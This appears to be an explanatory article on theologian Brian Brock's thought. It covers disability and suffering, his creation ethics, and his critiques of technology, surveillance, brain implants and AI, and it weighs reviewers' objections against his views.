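### Suffering, accidents and gender

Young agreed with much of the book but thought it lacked an account of failure. Her son Arthur's brain did not develop fully because the placenta did not give him enough food and oxygen. For years she saw this as a failure of her body and of God's creation, and she was relieved to accept it as an accident in an accident-prone world. After more than fifty years, she sees Arthur as a gift, though he still has periods of severe distress. She asked Brock how God relates to a world in which such things happen.

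Brock answered that "natural evil", the usual term for suffering that no person causes, is a category mistake. He places evil in human sin and cultural practices, and he could not accept that anyone God has made is shut out from fullness of life. He has never found that philosophical explanations of evil match what families go through. He would rather ask how a person can live through the suffering of disability as a share in Christ's cross. This may well be the better question for a pastor, but much of Arthur's distress seems to come when nobody is mistreating him, and Brock's account of sin does not explain it.

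Ian McFarland, another theologian in the symposium, agreed that unusual births should not be called evil but doubted that they are therefore good. A child with Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder that usually kills in early childhood, is good, but it does not follow that having the disease is good for the child. Brock and his wife had accepted treatment for Adam's heart problems, so they did not regard every part of his condition as a wonder to be welcomed. McFarland suggested that calling something a "wonder" should mean only that it is strange enough to make Christians think again about how to be a neighbour. He was also content to call such births accidents, since their meaning emerges later, as in any life.

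Brock says that Adam, who has an extra chromosome, is not an accident, or "at least no more than the rest of us", and that only popularisers talk of evolution throwing things up. But geneticists attribute most cases of Down syndrome to a chance error in cell division. Brock could accept this without losing anything, because an event can be random in the biologist's sense and still matter to God. McFarland's distinction between a child and the child's condition seems right, and it would let Brock keep nearly everything he says about Adam.

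Carolin Ahlvik-Harju, who wrote her doctorate on prenatal testing, asked whether anyone could still discuss pregnancy and abortion without discussing gender. She cited Finnish research in which male doctors were more likely than female doctors to steer women towards abortion after a test. Brock conceded much of this in his reply to Young. He wrote that pregnancy is inescapably a woman's experience, and that he knows this "in my head, but not in my body". His wife Stephanie had told him she wished she had read Young's first book about Arthur when Adam was small, above all for its account of a mother's guilt over her pregnancy. Brock treats his own blind spots as a reason to rely on scripture more than on his memories. It would have been equally reasonable to rely more on women's writing, as Ahlvik-Harju had suggested.

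### Disability

*Disability: Living into the Diversity of Christ's Body* (2021) is about half as long as *Wondrously Wounded*. Brock wrote it for pastors and congregations, and he applies the earlier book's argument to church practice, arguing that if every member brings a gift, a church has to change how it worships and organises itself to receive them all. The University of Aberdeen also lists a Chinese edition from Taipei, whose title means "God in a Wheelchair".

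### Joining Creation's Praise

Brock wrote in *Wondrously Wounded* that norms deny the variety of creatures. In his later, 1,192-page book *Joining Creation's Praise* (2025), he bases a complete Christian ethics on creatureliness. By this he means having a body, living in a material world among other creatures, and depending on a God who is still at work in it.

Brock thinks academic Christian ethicists have spent several decades on hard cases and single topics. One specialist writes about abortion, another about farming and a third about property, and they may never need to read one another. He argues that creatureliness connects these subjects. In Genesis, God puts the first human beings in a garden to tend it. Gardeners have to eat, have children, share the land with animals and neighbours, and need a home. So a question about food raises questions about animals, land and justice, and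 someone who answers it separately will probably miss what it depends on.

The book follows the first few chapters of Genesis and takes up subjects as they arise, including dominion, the Sabbath, work, marriage, death and politics. Brock treats Genesis as the start of a long conversation between God and creatures, in which human beings are, in the words of the publisher's catalogue, "often the least edifying contributors". He wants them to live in a more "dialogical" way, taking seriously and valuing their differences from other creatures, so dominion cannot mean domination. He asks what it can mean for a farmer to own cattle, or for a scientist to alter them, when God made these creatures and continues to care for them.

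Brock's ethics of creation starts from bodies and the material world, so he has no reason to dispute what biologists find there. But he doesn't think people can learn how to live from those findings. A biologist can explain how a cow digests grass, for example, but not whether anyone should keep ten thousand cows in a shed. For moral guidance Brock turns to Genesis, which he reads for the questions it raises for its readers and not as a rival theory of how species arose. The opening chapters describe a Creator who is active now, and on this view Christians learn how to live in the world by paying attention to him. Brock hopes to avoid two common mistakes with this approach. Natural theologians try to learn about God from nature by reason alone, and an ethicist who follows them may treat whatever seems natural as God's will. Fideists, who set faith against reason, quote scripture against the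 scientists.

This works well when scientists and Genesis address different questions, but it is harder when they seem to address the same one, such as whether death came into the world through human sin or existed for millions of years before humans.

Brock describes his tone as "invitational rather than argumentative". He says that he would falsify his own message if he tried to force readers to give up wrong ideas, or set himself up as an authority on what every Christian must do. This approach is consistent with what he wrote about principles in 2007, but it may give little help to a reader who interprets the same chapters of Genesis differently and wants to decide which reading is right. The interviewer for Personalist Manifesto(s), a former student, called the book a massive accomplishment and thought it would have intrigued Ellul.

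## What has he said about technology and artificial intelligence?

In *Christian Ethics in a Technological Age* (2010), Brock is more interested in the habit of treating food, work, sex and family life as technical matters than in particular machines. His later work on surveillance, brain implants and AI starts from the same concern.

### Technology as a way of living

Brock defines technology as "a mode of human action into which we are born", a definition that Thacker highlights in *What is a Christian’s responsibility in a technological age?* On this view, technology is a way of relating to creation and to other people. Brock thinks the usual view of technology, as a set of tools that people can use well or badly, is too narrow. For example, a woman who wears a watch to measure her sleep has learned to regard rest as a quantity that she can improve, and Brock would want to know how she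 came to see it that way.

Early in the book, he contrasts the biblical craftsmen Bezalel, who made the furnishings of Israel's tabernacle, and Demetrius, who made silver shrines of the goddess Artemis in Ephesus. Cameron writes in *Finding Life in a World Made Strange* (2012) that Brock uses them to argue that what people make is always connected to what they worship.

Heidegger wrote that modern people see the earth as a "standing reserve", a stock of raw material. They see a forest, for example, as so many cubic metres of timber. Brock takes from him the idea that this is a complete view of reality, in which it makes no practical difference whether God is at work in the world. But he does not fully agree with Heidegger, and Dyer notes that Brock calls Heidegger an "earth-centered relativist".

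Brock draws on Grant to explain the politics of technology. On this account, modern people see themselves as makers of history and think of freedom as the removal of whatever limits the will. Grant thought that when a liberal state declines to endorse any account of human excellence, efficiency becomes the standard by default, even though the state looks neutral. People also assume that a technology is neutral until somebody uses it, so they evaluate it only after they have built it.

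Brock learned from Foucault to look at daily habits. Foucault studied the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any prisoner at any time. Brock calls the design a "secularized parody" of the belief that God sees everything. Foucault found similar arrangements in schools, hospitals, armies and factories, where managers divide up space, rank people and time their movements. He also described "problematization", the process by which part of life comes to look like a problem that needs a solution. Brock adds that when managers divide work finely enough, workers need not think about what they are making, so a chemist can make napalm stickier without picturing anybody it will burn.

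Dyer says that none of these philosophers would have called himself a Christian, but Grant was an Anglican. Brock learns from the other two because he believes God has not let the secular West erase centuries of Christian influence on how it thinks. He therefore expects even opponents of Christianity to argue partly in its terms, as First Things' *Christ-marked* explains.

Cameron, who taught at Moore Theological College in Australia, admires the book but complains that Brock often asks readers to accept impressions that are hard to prove, such as Grant's view that Western societies exist chiefly to pursue technological efficiency. That claim needs a lot of evidence, because these societies also keep public holidays, protect draughty old buildings and spend heavily on people who will never work again.

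### Technology assessment and the ovum test

Brock opens and closes the book with technology assessment, the official forecasting that he had questioned in his thesis. Peter Leithart, in the Theopolis Institute's *Christian Ethics In Technological Age* (2018), summarizes Brock's objection that assessors cannot judge technology from outside because they bring technological assumptions about work, government and creation with them. For example, a ministry might ask an official to compare the cost, safety and effect on jobs of two milking robots without asking whether farmers ought to want to spend less time with their cows.

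Brock also thinks awe plays a large part. If a new machine is spectacular enough, its promoters never have to explain what it is for, and anyone who asks seems to be obstructing an inevitable future.

This is a real blind spot, but assessors can do more than Brock's argument suggests. An official who uses ordinary risk assessment methods to find that a pesticide is making farm workers ill is also paying attention to her neighbours.

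Brock's main example is a hypothetical machine for testing human eggs. In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and place an embryo in the womb. If they test embryos for genetic defects, they usually discard some. In *Book uncovers hidden moral complexities*, Sheridan (2022) explains that the machine would find defects before fertilisation, so clinics would destroy fewer embryos. An assessor would approve of the machine, and so might a Christian who objects to IVF only because embryos die.

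In Brock's analysis, the moral questions about IVF and genetic testing begin long before conception, with the assumptions behind the technology. He argues that IVF treats infertility as a woman's illness, and that genetic testing extends the treatment by "curing" her of the risk of having a child with a genetic defect. Someone must also choose which defects the machine will look for, and that person is deciding which lives are worth starting.

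Brock could have said more about men. Many couples turn to IVF because of a problem with the man's sperm, but the woman still takes the hormones and has the operation to collect her eggs. This makes it odder that people think of infertility as her illness, which supports his argument.

### Listening before choosing

Brock does not offer a better method for assessing technology, because he thinks modern people are already too attached to methods and that a theological one would just be another. In the second half of the book, he looks for another way to live and answers each of his three philosophers with a theologian.

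Brock answers Heidegger with Augustine, who thought that people misuse the world because their loves are out of order. Augustine did not object to technical skill, provided that people used it to serve others and were grateful for it. Brock then uses Barth to correct Grant's idea of natural order and to rule out a conclusion that a careless reader might draw from Augustine, that whatever human beings make is good because God makes things and they resemble God. For Barth, people discover the world's true order by looking at how God reconciled it to himself in Christ, which often contradicts common sense.

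Brock draws on Wannenwetsch's account of worship to answer Foucault. Schools and offices teach people to keep to a timetable and compete for rank, whereas in worship, according to Wannenwetsch, people listen together, learn to trust one another's words and practise being reconciled. Leithart stresses that Brock does not regard worship as a technology for producing good habits.

This is also why Brock is not a virtue ethicist, someone who thinks people become good mainly by practising good habits. In his view, people cannot use their habits to discover that those habits are bad. He gives priority to listening because God's word comes from outside their habits and can interrupt them.

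Brock thinks listening should lead to action for particular people. He describes the Christian life as "practical experimentation in attentiveness to God's love for concrete neighbors". Following Luther, he uses marriage as a model, because a husband promises to attend to one woman and can't learn from a general rule what she needs on a given day. Some critics object that this is no use for politics. Brock replies that the Good Samaritan took the wounded man to an inn, and that some inns are better places to leave him than others. He argues that people who have learned to notice their neighbours will see what is wrong with their institutions.

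Brock then returns to the egg test, which he discussed earlier under the title "Tabulating Fertility". The table of contents lists about nine pages on it, now titled "Receiving Fertility", in a chapter on the material world as a gift. Dyer reads Brock's theology as changing the questions people might ask. A couple might begin by asking which eggs are sound, and end by asking what they expect of a child and who would help them bring up a disabled one.

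Sheridan, however, says that Brock never fully connects the test to his conclusion that local congregations can deal with such questions. Brock does return to the case, but he doesn't make clear what a congregation should do for a couple with an appointment at the clinic.

### What reviewers wanted from him

Sheridan also wanted the book to say more about the good that technology does. Its cover is Brock's photograph of a baby under a blue light, with tubes attached. Sheridan recognised the light as a lamp that doctors use to treat dangerous jaundice, because his infant son had been treated with one. Brock acknowledges in the opening pages that technology saved Adam's life, and adds that people use the same skills against those they consider imperfect. Leithart points out that Brock thinks calls to roll back or freeze technology are ludicrous. In Brock's view, Christians may use and develop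 a technology if doing so is an act of love for actual neighbours, but they don't have to build something just because they can.

Dyer complains that it is hard to come away from reading Brock with "concrete actions or methods". He then suggests that perhaps he wants these only because the technological ideal has taught him to treat books as tools, and he really needs a new way of seeing. This is generous of him, but it makes Brock almost impossible to criticise, because it treats a reader's wish for guidance as a product of technological thinking. Cameron similarly says that defensive reviewers confirm Brock's thesis.

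Cameron offers a better defence with his own example. Some Amish families share a telephone in a hut in a meadow because they do not want to become people who break off a conversation at home to answer the phone. They have reached a definite decision that they can explain to a stranger, without applying a principle about telephones. Brock could have used more examples like this, though he does discuss food, blogging and the breeding of disease-resistant poultry.

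In a review for the *Christian Century*, Jana Bennett (2011), who later edited a journal with Brock, agreed that Christians should recover prayer and silence, but asked how ancient habits could do so much if nobody can get outside the technological age. Brock would presumably say that God can interrupt people who cannot free themselves. But technology would still shape how they listen, and they might hear only what suits them.

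In an endorsement reprinted by Mere Orthodoxy, Wannenwetsch wrote that it is easy to criticise "the technocratic spirit" (the confidence that experts can manage everything efficiently) and much harder to find an alternative. He thought Brock had succeeded. Much of Brock's alternative is Wannenwetsch's own, however, so he is not a neutral judge.

### Cameras and trust

*Seeing through the Data Shadow* (Brock, 2018) applies these ideas to surveillance, in a journal whose readers are mostly not theologians. Brock begins with the American theologian Amy Laura Hall, who had written in her local newspaper that a new traffic camera in her town was evidence of an "absence of neighborliness". She would rather have nosy neighbours tell her off for driving too fast. Hall had also listened to women in hospitals, schools and shops who said that cameras made them feel distrusted, which made it harder to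 care for people.

To support Hall, Brock draws on a history of seeing by the Swedish theologian Ola Sigurdson. Renaissance painters learned to arrange a scene around the eye of an imagined spectator. Descartes moved sight from the eye to the mind. After 1839, photographers could produce an image that no human eye had seen first. Each step made it easier for people to think of seeing as separate from their relationships. Photographs then lost their authority when digital photography let anyone with a home computer alter them, so viewers now have to rely on whoever shows them the picture.

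Brock uses "cameras" to mean every sensor that turns what people do, including making card payments and phone calls, into data. He calls data "only a shadow of the real" because somebody has to decide where to put a sensor and what it should detect. He expected security cameras to lose their authority as people learned how easily someone could tamper with the recordings. Doubt about recordings has grown, as he expected, now that AI can generate convincing video, but security cameras are still in use.

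Brock accepts that the law will have to challenge companies and agencies that watch others while staying out of sight, but he thinks citizens must also talk to the people who do the watching and get to know them. He finds a model in the gospels, where Jesus notices lepers and foreigners whom others have hidden away. This approach could work in a hospital, where a nurse can find the security manager and ask what he is looking for. It is much harder with Facebook, Brock's largest example, because software does most of the monitoring and the staff are thousands of miles away.

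The essay is also too critical of cameras. Hall cites the killing of Eric Garner by New York police in 2014 as proof that clear footage cannot reconcile a city's people. The footage did not reconcile anyone, but it showed people how Garner had died. Brock worries that the powerful usually watch everyone else, but in this case a bystander filmed the police.

### Implants and disabled people

In February 2022 Brock spoke at Palm Beach Atlantic University, a Christian university in Florida, at a forum on technology that drew about 300 people. According to the university's *Jess Moody Faith and Culture Forum Speakers Tackle AI, Tech and Future* (2022), he contrasted transhumanists, who want to use technology to repair the body and escape death, with Christians, who accept the body and its death and hope for resurrection.

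His example was Thibault, a Frenchman who had been paralysed in all four limbs for four years when he walked in a laboratory, in a robotic suit that he controlled with his mind. Brock said that Thibault may have had "a fun adventure in science" but was unlikely to move around any better in the years to come. He worried that institutions would rather spend money on making people statistically normal than on adapting shared spaces for disabled people, for example with ramps, which are cheaper than robotic suits and usable by more people.

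Brock pursued the subject in two book chapters. In *Transhumanism and Christian Metamorphosis* (2022), written for an Oxford handbook, he discussed hope. *The Lame to Walk and the Deaf to Hear* (2023) is subtitled "Why It Pays for Surveillance Capitalism to Exploit the Disabled". The main title recalls Matthew's gospel, where Jesus points to such healings as evidence of who he is, and Brock seems to suggest that technology companies want the same kind of credit.

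He made the argument to AI and Faith, which he has advised since December 2021. Surveillance capitalism is Shoshana Zuboff's term for business that profits from collecting data on people to predict and steer what they do. A company that could read signals from healthy brains would have an enormous new source of data, but most people find drilling into heads grotesque. Brock says companies therefore start with disabled people, because the public, assuming that disability is terrible, will not object. He calls the results "PR stunts" and says companies help disabled people only to win support for the technology.

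Later trials do not support the word "only". Card and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, reported on a man who could no longer speak intelligibly because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. University researchers implanted 256 electrodes in his brain, and a computer turned his attempts at speech into text with about 97 per cent accuracy. Over eight months he used it for more than 240 hours of conversation. This was one patient, but being able to talk to people again gave him much more than an adventure.

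Brock's argument about publicity is stronger. In 2024 Elon Musk's company Neuralink introduced its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in a live broadcast that showed him playing chess by moving a cursor with his thoughts. Arbaugh was clearly enjoying himself, and the broadcast was clearly good for Neuralink. A company can help a patient while also using him as an advertisement. Brock's better question is what Neuralink will want from its next customers.

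Brock told AI and Faith that employers would "almost inevitably" force implants on workers. He imagined a warehouse that required staff to scan bar codes with their eyes, and pointed to Amazon's treatment of people who miss efficiency targets. But a scanner on a glove does the same job without surgery, so an employer has little reason to pay for the operation. Brock's worry about workers who cannot refuse a device applies equally to the glove.

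### What he said about AI

The AI and Faith interview is Brock's fullest statement on AI. It is undated, but he gives Adam's age as 18 and alludes to Putin's troubles, so it is probably from 2022. It may predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November of that year.

Brock said the claim that AI is coming and people must get ready is "as speculative as the claim that the Kingdom of Heaven is coming". He meant that people making this claim were asking others to make sacrifices for a future that had to be taken on faith, and he wanted them to admit it. He was not necessarily calling the forecast false, since a Christian theologian presumably believes in the Kingdom of Heaven.

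The comparison is now out of date. AI is part of ordinary work and study, and a head teacher who has to decide whether pupils may use it is not making a leap of faith. Some of what the interviewers put to Brock is still speculative, such as Musk's forecast that people will have a "whole-brain interface with AI" by 2045. Brock also makes confident forecasts himself. At Palm Beach he treated implants in healthy brains as inevitable, which is very close to the way of talking he criticises.

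His other questions do not depend on when AI arrives. The main one is "To what end?" He distinguishes metamorphosis, a change that follows the world's existing logic, from transformation, which helps people live together in peace. A worker who takes a drug to outlast his colleagues has changed, but the competition is the same. Brock does not object to changing the body as such. When the interviewers asked whether he was ready to become a cyborg, he said he already was one, since he takes antibiotics and uses a spell-checker. He would accept further changes if they gave life to others, but not as an escape from death.

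Brock also fears that AI will help businesses take political power from governments. He compares data to oil and Mark Zuckerberg to John D. Rockefeller. If companies can influence people with nudges and hidden incentives, nobody has to persuade them in public. The comparison with Rockefeller is more hopeful than Brock makes it sound, because American courts broke up Rockefeller's company, Standard Oil, in 1911.

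The interviewers then raised China, where an authoritarian government might care less about civil liberties and so develop implants faster. That seems to give democracies a reason to hurry. Brock recognised the argument from the nuclear arms race and asked whether a country could ever say, "We're just not going to do that." He added that people who can hope only in military advantage have no obvious reason for faith. This may move a believer, but a defence minister has to consider what happens if the other side keeps developing implants. Brock's case would be stronger if he also discussed treaties, since rival states have sometimes agreed to limit weapons that neither wanted to give up alone.

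In the interview, Brock also suggests the sort of concrete step that Dyer found missing from the book. A congregation would go away together for a week without smartphones, then live normally for another week without them and see what goes wrong. He calls this "a diagnostic act". He does not carry a smartphone himself, and during the pandemic he found it almost impossible to fly through Amsterdam or Paris. He compares this with travelling with Adam, who cannot type passcodes or recite a PIN. A professor can buy a smartphone whenever he likes, so going without one will not teach him what Adam's life is like, but it does show him what now requires one.

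Brock has made no known public statements about AI in 2025 or 2026. His recent publications listed by the University of Aberdeen include essays on the "information society" and the "posthuman future", but none has AI in its title. In a two-part 2026 interview with the podcast So We Speak about his new book, *Joining Creation's Praise*, he discussed how screens and digital life affect attention, fear and worship.
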